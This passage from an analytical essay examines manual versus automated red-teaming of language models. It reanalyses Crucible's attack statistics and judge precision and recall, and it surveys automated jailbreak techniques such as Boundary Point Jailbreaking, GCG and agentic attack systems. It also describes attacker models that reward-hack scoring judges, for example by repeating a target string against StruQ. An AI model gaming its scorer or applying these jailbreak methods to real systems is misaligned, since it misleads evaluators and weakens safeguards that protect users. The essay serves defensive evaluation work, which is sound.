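The number of attempts partly determined whether a session was labeled manual or automated, so the labels also reflected persistence. Someone who sent five messages and gave up was counted as a manual failure. The paper reports an average of 8 attempts for manual sessions and 472.5 for automated ones, but 868 automated sessions of that length would contain about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the study's total. If the manual average is right, automated sessions averaged about 72 attempts.

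Even 72 attempts would be a large advantage over eight. If every attack were equally good, with a 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 4% in eight attempts and 30% in 72. This advantage matters to defenders because real attackers can use scripts too, but it does not show that scripts produce better attacks than people do.

Users also chose their own method. Those who wrote scripts may have been better at attacking models, or more determined, so they might have beaten the average by hand as well. Crucible supplied sample code, which reduced but did not remove the barrier to writing scripts.

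Judging roughly from the paper's results for each challenge, very little of the scripts' overall advantage comes from people using them on challenges that reward systematic search. If the users who only typed had attempted the challenges in the same proportions as those who used scripts, their success rate would still have been about 48%. Two challenges contribute more to the gap than the rest, because nobody solved them by typing alone, while about half of those who used scripts did. With the same adjustment, the gap is about 18 percentage points on the other 28 challenges, compared with 22 on all 30.

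All seven researchers work at Dreadnode, the AI security company that runs Crucible, and a company like that benefits if customers decide they need automated tools. The models were also weak by current standards, and many of the challenges ran on GPT-3.5. A fairer test would randomly assign users to type attacks by hand or script them, and give both groups the same amount of time.

### Where typing did better

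Successful manual solutions took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for automated ones. The ratio is 7.7, although the paper reports it as 5.2 and associates it with creative tasks. Mulla and colleagues warn that the comparison is subject to selection bias, because people tend not to write scripts for challenges they can solve quickly by hand.

The solve times also fit poorly with the claim that people excel at creative tasks and scripts at systematic search. Manual attacks were faster by a median of 13 minutes on the challenges the researchers classed as systematic exploration, while scripts were faster by a median of 12 minutes on those where the model was connected to other software. On one challenge about extracting a secret, the median time was 3.9 minutes by hand and 25.8 minutes by script, but the mean was 321 hours by hand and 0.6 hours by script. These times run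 from a user's first message to the solution and include any days spent away.

Attacks typed by hand had a higher success rate than scripted ones on five of the 30 challenges. These five included the most popular challenge, which 33% of people who typed their attacks solved, compared with 27% of those who used scripts, though only about 15 people used scripts on it.

Two of the paper's examples show how the methods differ. One person obtained a secret in 12 messages by framing the request as a guessing game, which got around the assumption that anyone who wants a secret will appear to be asking for it. An automated session tried 614 times to read a protected database table, mostly with small variations on the same request. The last reply said the request was not permitted but then listed the table's contents. Few people would have continued through 613 failures, but a program that searched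 replies for signs of refusal would have recorded the last reply as a failure too.

### How automated tests count successes that did not happen

Crucible could confirm solutions because it had planted the secrets. A test for dangerous advice usually has no such proof, so an automated attacker depends on a score from another program. If that score is wrong, the attacker can raise it without getting closer to its goal, which is known as reward hacking.

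An automated attack can earn a high score without testing the defence. This happened when Nasr and colleagues attacked StruQ, a defence that trains a model to ignore instructions hidden in its data. An attack on StruQ succeeds if the model prints a chosen phrase. The researchers trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce whatever earned a high score, and they based the score on how likely the target was to print the phrase. The attacking model could write both the phrase and the text around it, and it soon produced one string repeated many times. The score was high because language models tend to continue a repetition, so the result did not show whether StruQ could resist hidden instructions.

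When another language model scores the attacks, it can count too many successes or too few. *Precision* is the share of a judge's reported successes that are real, and *recall* is the share of real successes that it reports. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared judges with human majority votes on 596 replies. A classifier trained for the task had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974, so it would report about 117 successes for every 100 real ones. Three general chat models had precision between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. The one with the lowest recall would report about seven successes for every 100 real ones.

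The paper recommends correcting success rates for precision. This removes the false successes but does not restore the ones the judge missed, which requires recall as well:

real successes = reported successes × precision ÷ recall

For the classifier, the correction gives 117 × 0.835 ÷ 0.974, or about 100. It works only if the judge makes errors at the same rate in the new test, which is doubtful when attacks produce unusual text.

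In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 replies that a judge had marked as harmful, taken from five kinds of attack on four open-weight models. They considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and non-harmful replies.) The standard for harm was fairly lenient, since labellers could count a reply as harmful even if its instructions would not work.

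A judge's mistakes inflate success rates most for attacks that make many attempts. Best-of-N, for example, can send up to 10,000 variations of a request. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correction for precision. Using several judges did not reliably fix this, because on some requests they agreed almost unanimously on the wrong verdict.

The coin flip in the title refers to the accuracy of four other judges, which was barely above 50% on a balanced sample of these replies. The sample was unusually difficult because it contained only replies that a first judge had marked as harmful. The replies that judge marked as safe make up most of what attacks produce and are probably easier to judge on the whole. The finding is a good reason to distrust reported successes, but it does not mean that judges guess at random on everything.

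### Rewards and real bypasses at a bank

Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, describe the same problem in tests of financial-services guardrails at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. In each round of training, an attacking model wrote 12 attacks for each of four goals. A judge, in many cases Claude Opus 4.8, scored the replies, and training favoured the attacks that did better than others with the same goal:

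advantage = (reward − average reward for the goal) ÷ (standard deviation + 0.1)

Suppose eleven attacks fail and earn 0, while the judge mistakenly gives the twelfth a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.083 and the standard deviation is about 0.28. The false success has an advantage of about 2.4, and each of the others has an advantage of about −0.2. Training then makes the attacking model more likely to write attacks like the one the judge misjudged.

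In early evaluations, manual checks showed that the rewards could overstate the number of confirmed bypasses, but the paper gives no overall rate. The researchers later looked for credited successes in which the judge's explanation suggested it had noticed some other fault. They found 274. One author read the goal and reply in each case and found that none of the attacks had achieved its goal. It is unclear how common such errors were, because the researchers selected suspicious cases and do not report the total number of credited successes.

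The judge could make a similar error with Dana's office assistant. If an attack was meant to make the assistant forward the payroll file, but the assistant disclosed a colleague's phone number instead, the judge might record a success. The company should fix the disclosure, but counting it as a payroll breach would lead engineers to work on the wrong guardrail.

Some false successes came from the attack itself. In one task, the attacking model had to get a given piece of personal information past a detector. If the model left the information out, the detector would correctly find nothing, and the attack would appear to have evaded it. The training system therefore gave credit only if it found the information in the attack.

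Liu and colleagues also tested possible replacements for the judge. One, TypeSafe's Jev, rejected 223 of the 274 false successes and accepted the other 51. Another, Laya, was trained on Opus's verdicts and agreed with Opus on 92.3% of a larger set of replies. Since Opus had made the 274 mistakes, that agreement is weak evidence that Laya's verdicts are correct.

### How strong automated attackers were in 2026

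Automated attackers can still do harm when scoring is unreliable. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in February 2026, presents an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. According to the accompanying paper, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, the classifier-based defences on such systems had survived thousands of hours of expert and automated red teaming. The program received only the classifier's decision on whether to flag each attempt, with no score to show which failures came close.

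This is the clearest evidence that a program can succeed where long periods of earlier testing failed. Specialists at the institute devised the technique, so the result doesn't show that a program can do this without people. An attack that uses flags as feedback probably gets flagged many times before it works, so a company that monitors whole accounts, not only single messages, has a chance to notice it.

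Programs also became easier to use. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a system in which an operator states goals in ordinary language and an AI agent sets up and runs the attacks. In its builders' own case study, the agent pursued 68 goals against Meta's Llama Scout, running 674 attacks with a total of 7,727 trials in about three hours. No person wrote any code, and the reported success rate was about 85%. Llama Scout is an open-weight model from 2025, so the result shows how quickly a company can test a weak target but provides little evidence about the strongest ones.

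Results against newer models were less one-sided. For example, one adaptive attacker broke only 6 of 80 office scenarios under a low query limit. By late 2026, automated attackers could defeat at least some of the best defences when experts had designed the method and the program had enough attempts. It is unclear whether they had overtaken skilled people. The 29 scenarios that both people and a program attacked in 2025 are still the closest to a direct comparison, and both the models and the programs have improved since.

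### Dividing the work between people and programs

Most automated testing involves people. An operator may choose the goals and leave the rest to an agent, or a tester may find a promising idea by hand and have a program try hundreds of variations. For their reinforcement learning attacks, Nasr and colleagues gave the attacking model the section of each paper that explained how the defence worked. The expert red teamers who found universal jailbreaks in one of Anthropic's 2026 systems also used automated tools.

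Mulla and colleagues recommend combining human creativity with automated search, but their figures do not show that the combination works best. Users who mixed typing and scripts solved 63.1% of their challenges, compared with 76.9% for users who used only scripts. The difference is probably too large to be chance, but typing did not necessarily hinder the mixed group. Some users may have turned to scripts only after failing by hand, which would put more of the hard cases in that group. A proper test of the recommendation would give some testers a program and others none, with the same targets and the same number of hours.

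A report on a combined test also needs to record what the person and the program each did. Otherwise, if a person finds a weakness and a program produces 500 successful variations of it, the report could credit the program with 500 successes, although the developer has learned about only one weakness. It would be equally misleading to describe the test as manual if the program found the weakness and a person only confirmed it.

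### Cost, coverage and novelty

Automated attacks cost far less per attempt than hand-made ones, but some need a great many attempts. One such attack, GCG, uses a model's internal calculations to find a suffix of about 20 tokens. Its standard settings require 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries. Checking the results adds to the cost. In the sample from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people had to read 4.6 flagged replies for each one they judged harmful. At two minutes a reply, checking all 6,642 would take about 221 hours. A company that skips this work saves money but doesn't know how many of its apparent successes are real.

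A program can try every goal with every method it is given, in as many languages as the developer wants, and continue after repeated refusals. But people still choose those goals and methods. The system that attacked Llama Scout combined three types of attack with five ways of transforming the text, so its 7,727 trials did not test tactics outside those combinations. People leave different gaps. For example, none of Anthropic's 324 crowdworkers in 2022 tried to obtain malicious software.

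Automated attacks are also easier to repeat than manual ones. After a repair, a developer can rerun the same program with the same settings and number of queries, whereas a tester who has already broken the system knows more than they did the first time. But many attack programs choose their next attempts partly at random, so one run before the repair and one after it may give different results even if the repair had no effect.

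Novelty is harder to measure. The search program in the 2025 study usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries, which suggests that it could no longer generate useful new attacks. Liu and colleagues warn that in reinforcement learning a successful tactic can crowd out the others. But the 2025 program quickly found a way past MELON once it had a description of the defence, and the UK institute's technique did not rely on a library of existing jailbreaks.

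### Whether programs should replace manual testers

*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) argues for relying primarily on automated tools and keeping human experts for the most complex or novel attacks. It finds that automated testing consistently reveals weaknesses that manual and static tests miss, especially across several languages, over several turns, and with images or sound as well as text. Other reasons also favour automation. A company that changes its model or system prompt every week cannot organise a contest each time, and attackers can use programs too. Automation could also spare testers hours of coaxing abusive material out of a model.

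The objection to automating further is that a program works well only when someone has defined success precisely enough for software to recognise it. Success is easy to define when the attack aims to steal a password, but hard when it aims to produce a misleading summary, like the one that hid the caterer's prices from Dana. Testers can easily add this failure to the automated test, but only after someone has thought of it.

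Nasr and colleagues also argue from the history of the field. Researchers who studied image classifiers found that simple programs could fool them far more effectively than any person could, and many took the same approach to language models. In the rest of computer security, the best attacks have usually come from people who understood a particular system and used programs as tools. The 2025 results were closer to this second pattern, although the UK institute's technique suggests that the advantage may be shifting toward automated attacks.

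The choice also depends on how much harm a failure could do. For a shopping assistant that can only recommend products, frequent automated tests and an occasional manual review may be enough. For an agent that can send money, or a filter meant to stop weapons advice, a developer should also pay skilled people to attack each substantially new defence, give them the best available programs, and have someone other than the attacker read the claimed successes.
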